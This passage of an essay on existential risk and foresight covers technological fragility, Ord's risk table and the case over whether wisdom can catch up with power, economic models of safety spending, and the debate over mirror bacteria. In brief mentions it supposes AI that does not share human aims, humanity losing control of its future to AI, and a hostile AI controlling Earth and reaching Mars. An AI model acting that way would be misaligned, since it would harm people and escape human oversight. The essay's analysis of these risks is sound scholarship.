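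One of Ćirković's notes contains better evidence for mapping. H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel, which inspired Szilard. People can sometimes foresee a weapon decades before they can make it, because they only need to imagine someone using a large amount of energy to destroy things. Hidden side effects are harder to foresee. In 1930 a map of technologies would have shown that CFCs led to better refrigerators, but not to ozone loss. The map would therefore be most useful against Types 1 and 2a, where foresight is not the main problem. It might also show terrorists where to look. Bostrom warns that assessing risks can increase them in this way, so the most useful parts of the map might have to stay secret.

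### Harmless inventions that add up

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that a civilisation could destroy itself without drawing a black ball at all. New technologies depend on older ones, and if many parts must all work for the whole to work, the whole is much less reliable than any part. With *N* independent parts, each with a chance *F*ᵢ of failing in a given period, the chance that the whole fails is

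$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i)$$

If a system has 100 parts and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will fail. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and when one of these fails, it can fail for every farm at once. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers that had tried to protect their supply chains found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

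Manheim hypothesises that if technology develops indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a complete collapse is almost certain. For this to happen, he says, new technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one vital system, such as agriculture. Society must not become so rich that spare capacity costs almost nothing, and at least some weaknesses must be hard to find in advance. For a single failure to become a general collapse, people must also have lost the ability to return to simpler methods, and failures must spread or share a cause.

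Failures must also be rare. If systems broke down often, people would notice the weakness and fix it while it was small. Moderate spending on safety could therefore make things worse, by preventing the small failures that would have given a warning and letting the system grow more complicated before it breaks. This is a good reply to Wildavsky, whose case for resilience depends on having mistakes to learn from.

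Engineers can build for resilience if they choose to, and Manheim gives the example of computer networks, which keep working when individual machines fail. But he argues that engineers design for the faults they expect and leave the system exposed to the rest, and that they have too little incentive to do more. A company can lose no more than its own value, however much damage its failure does to others, so it will spend less on reliability than would be best for everyone.

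Fragility is therefore partly a failure of foresight and partly a failure of coordination. Police cannot prevent it, because nobody involved is breaking the law or wishes any harm. Manheim recommends funding technologies that make systems more resilient and thinking harder about how new ones might fail. The argument is again weakest in the step to extinction, because a collapse of modern farming could kill billions, but some survivors would know how to grow food without satellites.

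### How much depends on foresight

Bostrom calls more caution and more risk assessment "a weak and limited strategy". He thinks one actor's caution would do essentially nothing about Type-1 and Type-2b vulnerabilities and might not help much with Type-2a. If he is right, most of the vulnerable world hypothesis is about what people would do with destructive power they fully understood, and it could be true even if technology had no unforeseen side effects.

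Foresight can also give people time to prepare in these cases. If people had known in 1900 that nuclear weapons could be easy to make, they would have had more than thirty years to prepare before Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. They might not have used that time, since governments have had even longer to reduce the danger from the bombs they actually built, and that danger remains.

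Only Type-0 directly supports the claim about foresight. It describes how a careful, well-governed civilisation could destroy itself by mistake, without villains or rivals. This shows that the danger is conceivable, but Bostrom gives no reason to think it is common, and neither the burning atmosphere nor the strangelets turned out to be real. The strong form of the claim, that extinction is the default, would require many such hidden dangers, or one that nearly every civilisation runs into. The danger would also have to kill everyone, not just 15 per cent of the population.

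If hidden dangers of this sort were common, the High-tech Panopticon would be the wrong thing to build. It could let the police see what everyone was doing, but in a Type-0 disaster the police, the scientists and the government would all have approved the experiment.

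## Whether wisdom can catch up with power, since 2020

Closer surveillance cannot prevent a fatal experiment that the police, the scientists and the government would all approve. Somebody would have to judge the experiment better. Ord sees humanity's whole situation in the same way. He argues in *The Precipice* that people's power to change the world has grown enormously, while their wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all".

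Ord takes the idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote in the 1990s that we had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Sagan imagined that on many planets an intelligent species discovers the laws of nature and very soon makes things that can transform or destroy its world. Some civilisations die, while others limit what their members may do and survive this "time of perils". The phrase now refers to the view that existential risk is currently high but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

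Ord dates the start of this period to the first atomic explosion. He puts the existential risk over the twentieth century at about 1 in 100 and the risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, mostly from AI and engineered diseases. He expects the risk to rise with each later century if power keeps growing faster than wisdom. Even if it stayed at 1 in 6, the chance of lasting ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent. He concludes that the period must be short, because either people will reduce the risk or it will destroy them.

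That conclusion depends on how high the risk is. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord conceded that at a risk of 1 per cent a century the period could go on for a very long time. At that rate, the chance of survival would take about 69 centuries to fall to 50 per cent.

Ord thinks humanity will probably survive, but he also writes that people will in all likelihood lose their future unless they act decisively in the next few centuries. That warning is close to the strong form of the claim, in which catastrophe is the default and only unusual steps prevent it. Ord is hopeful because he expects people to take those steps.

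### What wisdom covers

Ord lists "maturity, coordination and foresight" among the things humanity lacks. All three were scarce during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which he describes at length.

President Kennedy's advisers drew up plans to bomb and invade Cuba after discovering Soviet missiles there. They assumed that the Soviets would meet a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They did not know that the Soviets had brought 158 nuclear warheads to the island, more than 90 of them for small weapons meant to destroy an invasion fleet. Their ignorance of these warheads was a failure of foresight, while the rivalry that had brought the missiles to Cuba was a coordination failure.

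During the Cuban missile crisis, an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain thought war might already have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board, refused his consent. Arkhipov showed more restraint than the captain with no better information, and such restraint is presumably part of what Ord means by maturity. Ord estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis would have led to nuclear war, but he warns against treating this as the chance of human extinction.

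It is harder to say whether wisdom in this broad sense is growing. Ord told his interviewers that power has grown exponentially on many measures, but that wisdom and institutional ability have done so on few. He does not say what the measures of wisdom are. Similarly, in 1921 Korzybski described social knowledge as growing in fixed steps but gave no unit for counting them. If nobody measures wisdom, the lack of data showing growth is not evidence that it has stood still.

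Whether wisdom can catch up with power is partly testable. Forecasting tournaments score predictions, and historians can measure how long governments take to act on a warning. Individual cases point both ways. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two superpowers set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate faster. In 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British laboratory through a badly maintained pipe. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and the virus leaked again two weeks later.

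COVID-19 was a larger test, and in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord contrasted the technical response with the political one. Scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, although developing one had typically taken decades. But countries stopped cooperating after a few months, and the British and American governments spent disappointingly little on defence against future pandemics. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control also did worse than Ord had expected. One explanation he had heard was that they had lost the necessary skills through decades without practice. If so, wisdom differs from technical knowledge in that an institution can lose it without anyone noticing until the next emergency.

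Ord treats humanity as a single agent. If we scale a typical mammal species' million years to a human life of eighty, humanity is now sixteen. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) ask who Ord means when he writes of what "we" should do to reach safety. They argue that people disagree about which risks are worth taking, and that a small group of researchers and wealthy donors has had most of the influence. They want a much wider public to make these choices. Their objection resembles Dawsey's complaint that Anders blamed all of humanity for decisions that only some people make. A wiser public would not have helped in 1962, when a few dozen people made the decisions in secret.

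### Estimating dangers that nobody can name

Human extinction has no past cases to count, so estimates of the total risk rest on judgement. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100, according to the philosopher David Thorstad in *High risk, low reward*. The astronomer Martin Rees had put the chance of civilisation collapsing by then at 50 per cent. Ord's figure of 1 in 6 is for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction, but Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists often report it as the chance of extinction.

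Ord breaks the total down in a table, which Michael Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, reproduces.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
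| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |

The estimates add up to about 19 per cent. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is about 18 per cent, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6.

For AI, Ord assumed a 50 per cent chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20 per cent chance that they would then lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives his figure of 10 per cent.

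The last two rows are the most relevant to foresight. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a review, gives the same figures for both and lists what "other" covers: oppressive regimes that become permanent, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and "our most radical scientific experiments". The 1 in 50 estimate for "other" therefore combines hidden dangers from experiments, like those people feared from colliders, with four other risks.

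For the unforeseen risks, Ord asked what dangers scientists in 1930 would have listed for the next hundred years. They would have left out nuclear weapons, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938, as well as engineered pandemics and AI. Ord sees no slowdown in the discovery of new existential risks, so today's list is probably incomplete too. According to Dickens, Ord did not go above 1 in 30 mainly because he expects people to be taking better precautions by the time the new dangers appear. These are good reasons to include a row for unforeseen risks, but they do not settle whether the figure should be 1 in 30, 1 in 10 or 1 in 300.

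On Ord's numbers, natural causes accounted for about a hundredth of the risk in the twentieth century, so a list of dangers from 1930 could have missed nearly all of it. That might suggest a much higher figure today, but people may understand a danger by the time they cause it, even if nobody can name it now. Nuclear weapons were unforeseen in 1930 but well understood by the time anyone could fight a war with them, apart from the smoke and cold, which scientists recognised only in the early 1980s. So some of the 1 in 30 comes from future dangers that people will understand in time but fail to prevent. But some of the risk from AI and engineered diseases could come from effects that nobody expects. The table sorts dangers by technology, so it doesn't show how much of the total is due to poor foresight.

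Dickens cites a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong that put the risk from "unknown consequences" at 0.1 per cent over a century, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure for unforeseen risks. Dickens suspects that the unknown risks may exceed the known ones, because the most recently discovered dangers look the most serious. He is no more than 50 per cent confident in this argument, and he describes a good alternative explanation, that people may overestimate any danger they do not yet understand and lower the estimate as they learn more. Our survival over thousands of centuries shows that asteroids rarely threaten a species, but we have no comparable record for a ten-year-old technology. The fears about a burning atmosphere and strangelets fit this alternative explanation, since both dangers looked more alarming before physicists had studied them.

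Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The review of his estimates finds this range surprisingly narrow, and Pamlin and Armstrong's figure falls well outside it. One reader replied that we cannot check such estimates, because there are too few of them and most concern events that are unlikely or far away. Cremer and Kemp make a similar point and add that putting a number on a guess makes it seem scientific. They note that economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. Fodor (2020) argues that Ord dramatically overestimates the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. If Fodor is right, the total risk is much lower, and unforeseen risks make up a larger share of it.

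Cremer and Kemp's more important criticism is that a list of separate dangers leaves out how they combine. A civilisation could understand every item on a list like Ord's and still fail to foresee what two of them would do together. Suppose governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. This may be safe as long as it continues, but if a nuclear war or a solar flare stops the spraying for years, the planet warms very quickly, and people must cope with that on top of the first disaster. Specialists in climate risk therefore consider how vulnerable and exposed people are and the dangers of the response, as well as the original hazard.

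In his 2024 talk, Ord reviewed how four of the risks had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees down to 2.5 to 4 degrees. The first change was at least partly due to people's efforts. The second only showed that the risk had been lower than people feared, so the estimated risk can fall even when people's behaviour hasn't improved.

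Ord thought the risk of nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting Russian and American arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for nuclear arms control work had withdrawn. For pandemics and AI, he found changes in both directions. One reassuring change was that the leading AI systems no longer acted as agents that pursued goals, but he expected people to build agents out of them, and companies have since done so. He gave no new figures because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much.

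In a more recent survey covering AI alone, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Andrew Leigh reports in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. This is roughly in line with Ord's 1 in 10, though the researchers may have heard of his estimate or others like it.

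### Three illustrations

Simple arithmetic can show what it would take for wisdom to catch up with power, even if nobody knows the real numbers. The figures in these three illustrations are invented, except for the dates.

The first concerns what we can learn from having survived so far. Eighty-one years have passed since 1945. If the yearly risk of extinction, *r*, has been constant, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *r*)^81. This falls to 5 per cent when

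$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/81} \approx 3.6\%$$

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, humanity's record of surviving man-made dangers rules out only extinction risks above about 3.6 per cent a year, even if we ignore the observation selection effect. A risk that high would give a 97 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Humanity would have to survive for about 3,000 years to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent a year by the same method. Our species has existed for 200,000 years, so the method limits the natural risk to about 1 in 67,000 a year. The past is therefore good evidence that natural risks are small, but it provides very little evidence about man-made ones.

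For the second illustration, suppose that a civilisation adopts 100 new technologies and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a hidden effect that would kill everyone. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

If researchers find nine in ten fatal effects in time and people abandon those technologies, the risk falls to about 1 per cent. But if the civilisation adopts 1,000 technologies instead of 100, the risk returns to 9.5 per cent. Better foresight reduces the danger only if it improves faster than the number of technologies grows.

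Finding a fatal effect also helps only if people act on the warning. If researchers still catch nine in ten fatal effects but rivalry leads people to ignore half of the warnings, the risk from 100 technologies is about 5.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Coordination failure accounts for most of that risk. Catching every fatal effect would lower it only to about 4.9 per cent if people still ignored half of the warnings.

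In the third, the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year. If it never changes, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37 per cent and the chance of lasting for ever is zero. If it instead stays at 0.1 per cent for the first century and halves at the start of every later one, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2. The chance of lasting for ever is e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. It is above zero only because the hazards have a finite sum, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general condition.

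When the risk starts to fall matters as much as how fast it falls. If the risk is 1 in 6 in the first century and the hazard halves every century after that, humanity has a 69 per cent chance of surviving forever. If the hazard stays at its first level for five centuries before starting to halve, the chance is 33 per cent.

The second and third illustrations together make the question of whether wisdom can catch up more exact. If the number of new technologies doubles every century, the share of fatal effects that people miss or ignore must fall by more than half every century, indefinitely, for wisdom to catch up. If that share falls by 60 per cent each century, the risk shrinks by a fifth each century, and a civilisation that starts with a 9.5 per cent risk has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

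This is more demanding than the time of perils, which only requires the risk to fall to a low level and stay there. But a low enough level would be nearly as good for any practical purpose. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a century, which is about Ord's figure for natural risks, the chance of survival would take about 690,000 years to fall to 50%.

### Thorstad's objection

This arithmetic gives no reason to expect the risk to fall, and Thorstad argues that people who believe in high existential risk have not supplied one either. They think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise as technology becomes more powerful. Sagan and Ord expect wisdom to reverse this, but Thorstad finds their argument "thin on details". They hardly explain what it means for humanity to become wise, why its wisdom should increase dramatically,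 or how this would make the risk fall so far and so soon.

Thorstad tests two ways of filling in the details. One comes from Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudice declines and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad agrees that this may happen but considers such trends too modest and too familiar to reduce the risk many times over. Bostrom did not claim that greater sanity would be enough.

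Ord's idea of civilisational virtues is that humanity as a whole might become more prudent, patient or united even if the average person did not, just as a well-run committee can be more careful than its members. Thorstad examines two of these virtues, unity and patience. A united humanity would protect everyone, whereas each country now protects mainly its own citizens. But a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would be protecting only twenty times as many people as before, so reducing the risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. For China and India, each with more than 15 per cent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Some countries have tried to make government more patient by appointing commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and their governments now pay more attention to the climate as a result. Thorstad doubts that voters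 would accept a government much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity includes how much more a united humanity would care about the danger, but omits that rivalry creates some of the danger. If the world had had one government in 1962, nobody would have shipped missiles to Cuba. Unity could therefore reduce the risk of war by much more than a factor of twenty, although it would do less about accidents and might increase the risk of a permanent tyranny. At Ord's 1 in 6 risk per century, humanity's chance of survival falls to one half after about 380 years. Even a twentyfold reduction in that risk would extend this to about 7,600 years.

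Ord's more recent proposals also add some of the missing detail. His goal, which he calls "existential security", is a world that has dealt with its current dangers and has norms, treaties and institutions to prevent new ones. He also describes technologies that would reduce the danger without making anyone wiser. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, and could detect an unknown virus by its growing share of successive samples. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could slow the spread of almost any airborne disease. These measures protect only against disease, but they require little of the public and also help against ordinary colds and influenza, so governments have reasons to pay for them apart from fear of extinction.

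Thorstad also considers whether settling other planets could end the time of perils. He accepts that this would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but these account for very little of the risk in Ord's table. A hostile AI that controlled the Earth, or a group that had designed a disease to kill everyone, could probably reach a colony on Mars. Settlements around other stars would be safer because of the distance, but people will not build them for many centuries, and by Ord's estimate humanity does not have that long.

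If Thorstad is right, his objection is reassuring about the strong form of the claim only to people who already think the risk is much lower than Ord does. It does not lower the present risk, which he accepts for the sake of argument. If that risk is about 1 in 6 per century, and people have no good reason to expect it to fall, extinction or something as bad is likely within a thousand years.

Power could also grow more slowly and give wisdom time to catch up. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers on existential risk seldom consider this, because they tend to assume that people will eventually build every useful technology. But a 1976 treaty banned hostile changes to the weather after the United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, and it seems to have stopped most research on the subject. Cremer and Kemp also ask why changing the order in which technologies arrive, as Bostrom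 recommends, should be easier than a ban. Reordering requires predicting which of many technologies that do not yet exist will be dangerous, whereas a ban requires a judgement about only one. Ord replies in effect that a civilisation without advanced technology would eventually die in a natural disaster. But on his own figures that would probably take hundreds of thousands of years, so a pause of a century or two would add very little natural risk.

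### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Economists have suggested that the risk might fall as people become richer, even without greater wisdom. As incomes rise, each extra purchase adds less to people's lives, while they lose more by dying early, so they should spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. Something similar may happen with pollution, which in some countries rises during industrialisation and falls once people are rich enough to care about clean air. Economists call this rise and fall an environmental Kuznets curve.

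Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to extinction in 2020, in the first version of the model he later developed with Philip Trammell. Thorstad sets out the equations. One part of the economy produces ordinary goods, *C*, and the other produces safety, *D*:

$$C = a^{\alpha} L_C \qquad D = b^{\alpha} L_D$$

Here *a* and *b* are the levels of technology in the two parts, *L*_C and *L*_D are the numbers of people who work in them, and α measures how much technology adds to output. The hazard rate is

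$$\delta = k\, C^{\varepsilon} D^{-\beta}$$

where *k* is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. If ε is ½ and β is 1, doubling both outputs cuts the hazard by 29 per cent. If ε is 1 and β is ½, doubling both raises it by 41 per cent, and people must quadruple their output of safety to keep the hazard where it was. In general, the hazard falls when β times the growth rate of safety is greater than ε times the growth rate of consumption.

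This model is probably the most exact version of the claim that wisdom must catch up with power. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough and ε is not too much larger than β, the best policy is to move more and more workers into safety. The hazard may rise for some centuries, but it then falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving for billions of years.

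Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two doubts. The first is that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction worry about technology, such as engineered plagues. Technology also affects both parts of the economy, and work on safety can itself be dangerous. For instance, a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely address this doubt in a later version of the model, which lets new technology raise the risk directly, and they still find cases in which faster growth makes survival more likely.

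The second doubt is harder to answer. The good outcome requires societies to divide their resources in the best possible way, and there are strong reasons to expect them to spend too little on safety. Leigh's lecture examines these reasons in detail. He treats the probability of extinction as rising with a stock of dangerous capability and falling with a stock of defensive capacity, so a society becomes safer only if its defences grow fast enough to outweigh the new dangers. In biotechnology, cheaper DNA synthesis adds to the first stock and rapid diagnostic tests add to the second.

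Leigh argues that markets favour growth in dangerous capabilities over growth in safeguards. A company that builds a more capable product can sell it, but a company that invents a safeguard also benefits its rivals and future generations, who don't pay for it. Politicians face a similar bias, because voters notice when a government handles a disaster well but not when it prevents one. And if officials underestimate the risk, they may choose a path of growth that only appears efficient.

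The history of everyday hazards is more encouraging. Leigh points out that early cities and factories raised death rates, but that richer societies later paid for sewers, hospitals and safer workplaces. That rise and fall resembles the hump in the model. But cholera and factory accidents killed people every year, so survivors could see the harm and check whether the spending reduced it. People can't check spending on extinction risk this way, because human extinction would happen only once.

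Rich societies do not yet seem to be buying this kind of safety on a large scale. In 2020 the organisation behind the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant, as Wiblin and colleagues note. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculated how much people should pay to reduce the risk from AI if they care only about themselves. The answer is 1 per cent of national income a year in some versions of his model and more than 8 per cent in the main one. If Jones is even roughly right, disregard for future generations cannot fully explain the low spending. People either think the risk is much smaller than he assumed or expect someone else to pay.

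Leigh wants governments to ask how each new technology affects the hazard rate as well as output. Insurers can answer the equivalent question about houses because about 1 in 300 catches fire each year and they have long records of which ones. No such records exist for a new technology, so a government that followed his advice would have to rely on the same kind of judgement that produced Ord's table.

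## Mirror bacteria, a danger described before anyone can build it, since 2024

Biologists have twice tried to judge the danger of a new kind of organism before it could hurt anyone, though the first time, in the 1970s, they already knew how to make it.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in some rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and settled in people. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have, or DNA from tumour viruses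 and other animal viruses. No law required the pause, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Laboratories would need physical barriers, and for riskier experiments scientists would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments still seemed too dangerous to do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated. In one test, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself.

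The fears now look exaggerated. Nobody has traced an epidemic or a cancer to these experiments, and people with diabetes have injected insulin from recombinant bacteria since 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later decided that the alarm was unjustified. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and the pause delayed work in one field by less than a year. The guidelines were still in place in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research".

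The organisers of Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union later used the new methods in its secret weapons programme. The meeting dealt with accidents by well-meaning scientists, and it took place after scientists already had the capability. The second attempt began in December 2024 and concerns organisms that nobody can make yet.

### Left-handed and right-handed life

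Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove, and turning one form never makes it match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed.

A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. On its own it would work just as well as the original, because its parts would still fit one another. Someone would have to build it, because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules of existing life at once.

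Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could do unprecedented and irreversible harm. The 38 signatories, who included two Nobel laureates, published the article in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that living things attack bacteria mostly by binding to molecules of a particular shape, and that this binding would fail if the shape were reversed.

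Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, review the natural enemies of bacteria. The most common cause of death is infection by viruses called phages. A phage makes the cell copy its genes, but a mirror cell's machinery could not read them. Single-celled grazers might swallow a mirror bacterium but fail to digest it. Many of the poisons that bacteria use on each other would not bind to it.

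Animals have two lines of defence against microbes, and the second depends on the first. Receptors first detect molecules typical of microbes and trigger an immune response. Other cells then cut the microbe's proteins into pieces and display them, which prompts the body to make antibodies and other defences aimed at that microbe. Mirror molecules would probably not trigger the receptors. Experiments also show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small wounds and leaks in the gut, and healthy people clear them without noticing. If the defences did not respond, even a bacterium with no toxins could multiply until its numbers alone caused harm.

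A mirror bacterium could not eat most sugars found in nature, because they have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, including glycerol, many fatty acids and minerals such as phosphate. These exist in soil, water and animal tissue, so Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to grow slowly but not to starve.

Whether they would spread depends on the difference between the rate at which they divide, *b*, and the rate at which they die, *d*:

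$$r = b - d$$

An example with invented figures shows how the outcome depends on what kills the bacteria. Ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day and die at the same rate, so their number stays level. A mirror version divides at a quarter of that rate. If viruses and grazers cause nine tenths of the deaths and the mirror version escapes them all, *r* is 0.25 − 0.1, or 0.15 a day, and the population doubles about every five days. But if drought, cold and other causes unrelated to handedness account for four tenths of the deaths, *r* is 0.25 − 0.4, and the population halves about every five days. The same organism could therefore overrun one place and die out in another, which is why the warning concerns what might happen in many environments over many years, as repeated arrivals give the bacteria more chances to take hold.

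Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The technical report, which Hanks quotes, adds that the bacteria might drive vulnerable species to extinction. Neither source gives a probability of human extinction. Still, mirror bacteria fit the claim about unforeseen extinction better than any other example so far. They might spread everywhere, travel with people and destroy survivors' food sources, without anyone intending it. People in sealed shelters could survive for a while, but they would need to grow food without ever letting the bacteria in.

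### The people who had wanted to build it

Early enthusiasts saw reversed handedness as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis* (2012), proposed mirror life as a contained system. On this view, it could not infect ordinary organisms or catch anything from them, because they could not interact with it. As with CFCs, the property that made mirror life seem safe also meant that nothing would remove it.

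Church later signed the warning. Several other signatories had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal, and some had worked towards it before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Most of the group say they were sceptical at first. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own interests, unlike the physicists who vouched for their own colliders.

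WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, but that nobody assessed them thoroughly until building the organisms began to look possible. In 2010, *Wired* magazine had already run a headline saying that mirror-image cells could transform science or kill us all.

Estimates of when mirror bacteria could be built vary. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was probably at least a decade away. Two of the signatories, writing for Think Global Health, estimated 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports the same range and a cost of about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years and quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, on why the range is so wide: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

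### What the objections leave standing

In January 2025, the British government's chief scientific adviser brought together twelve experts, two of whom had signed the warning. The meeting notes, Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), are less alarming than the *Science* article. They describe mirror organisms as "at least decades away" and extremely difficult to create, if possible at all. They also note that the same mismatch that might let a mirror bacterium escape the immune system might stop it from invading cells and causing disease, and nobody knows which effect would matter more.

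Cooper and Sweere accept that the specialised molecules ordinary pathogens use to cause disease would probably fail in mirror form, but they argue that a bacterium does not need them if the body never clears the infection. Their evidence comes from people with rare genetic disorders that disable one part of the immune system. Two such disorders, one affecting the signals that warn of infection and the other the display of protein fragments to immune cells, kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. A mirror infection would probably impair both functions at once.

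The comparison is imperfect, because some defences do not depend on handedness. Immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres, for example, and attack what they swallow with reactive chemicals. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, add that the anthrax bacterium has a coat made of a mirror amino acid, and that a vaccine based on this coat has produced antibodies. They conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but say they would not want to rely on this one kind of response. Much depends on whether the defences work in parallel, in which case those that still function can make up for the others, or in sequence, in which case one failure stops every later step.

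Some existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria because their molecules have no handedness. But antibiotics usually reduce an infection to a level that the patient's immune system can clear, and the immune system might do little against mirror bacteria. No one could treat a forest or an ocean with antibiotics, a point also made in the British notes.

Imperiale and Casadevall raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist. Biologists cannot grow about 99 per cent of microbes in the laboratory, and some might fail to grow because they need food of the opposite handedness. If so, the rest of life would already be coping with them, and the danger would be smaller than it looks. They stress that they have no evidence for this, and it does not change their verdict.

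The objection most relevant to foresight is that people cannot know the risks in advance. According to the British notes, we won't understand many of them unless mirror life comes into being. Michael Kay, one of the signatories, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate. Cooper and Sweere think the outline is nevertheless clear, because chemists have made and studied mirror molecules for decades and can test how immune cells or digestive enzymes respond to them. Researchers can also study an ordinary bacterium surrounded by mirror food to learn about a mirror bacterium surrounded by ordinary food, because the two situations are symmetrical. Neither Cooper nor Sweere is a neutral judge, since Cooper signed the original warning and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the signatories use to organise meetings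 on the risks. But others can check these tests, and physicists could offer no such tests for strangelets.

The warning does not need to be certain to justify holding back. Suppose that there is only a 1 per cent chance that mirror bacteria would spread as feared, a 1 per cent chance that a laboratory strain would ever escape, and a one-in-ten chance that global spread would then kill everyone. The risk is

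$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10^{-5}$$

or one in 100,000, a hundred times Price's limit of one in 10 million. A 1 per cent chance of escape is not pessimistic. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to dangerous pathogens, mostly by accident. Engineers could make the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but someone else could undo that later.

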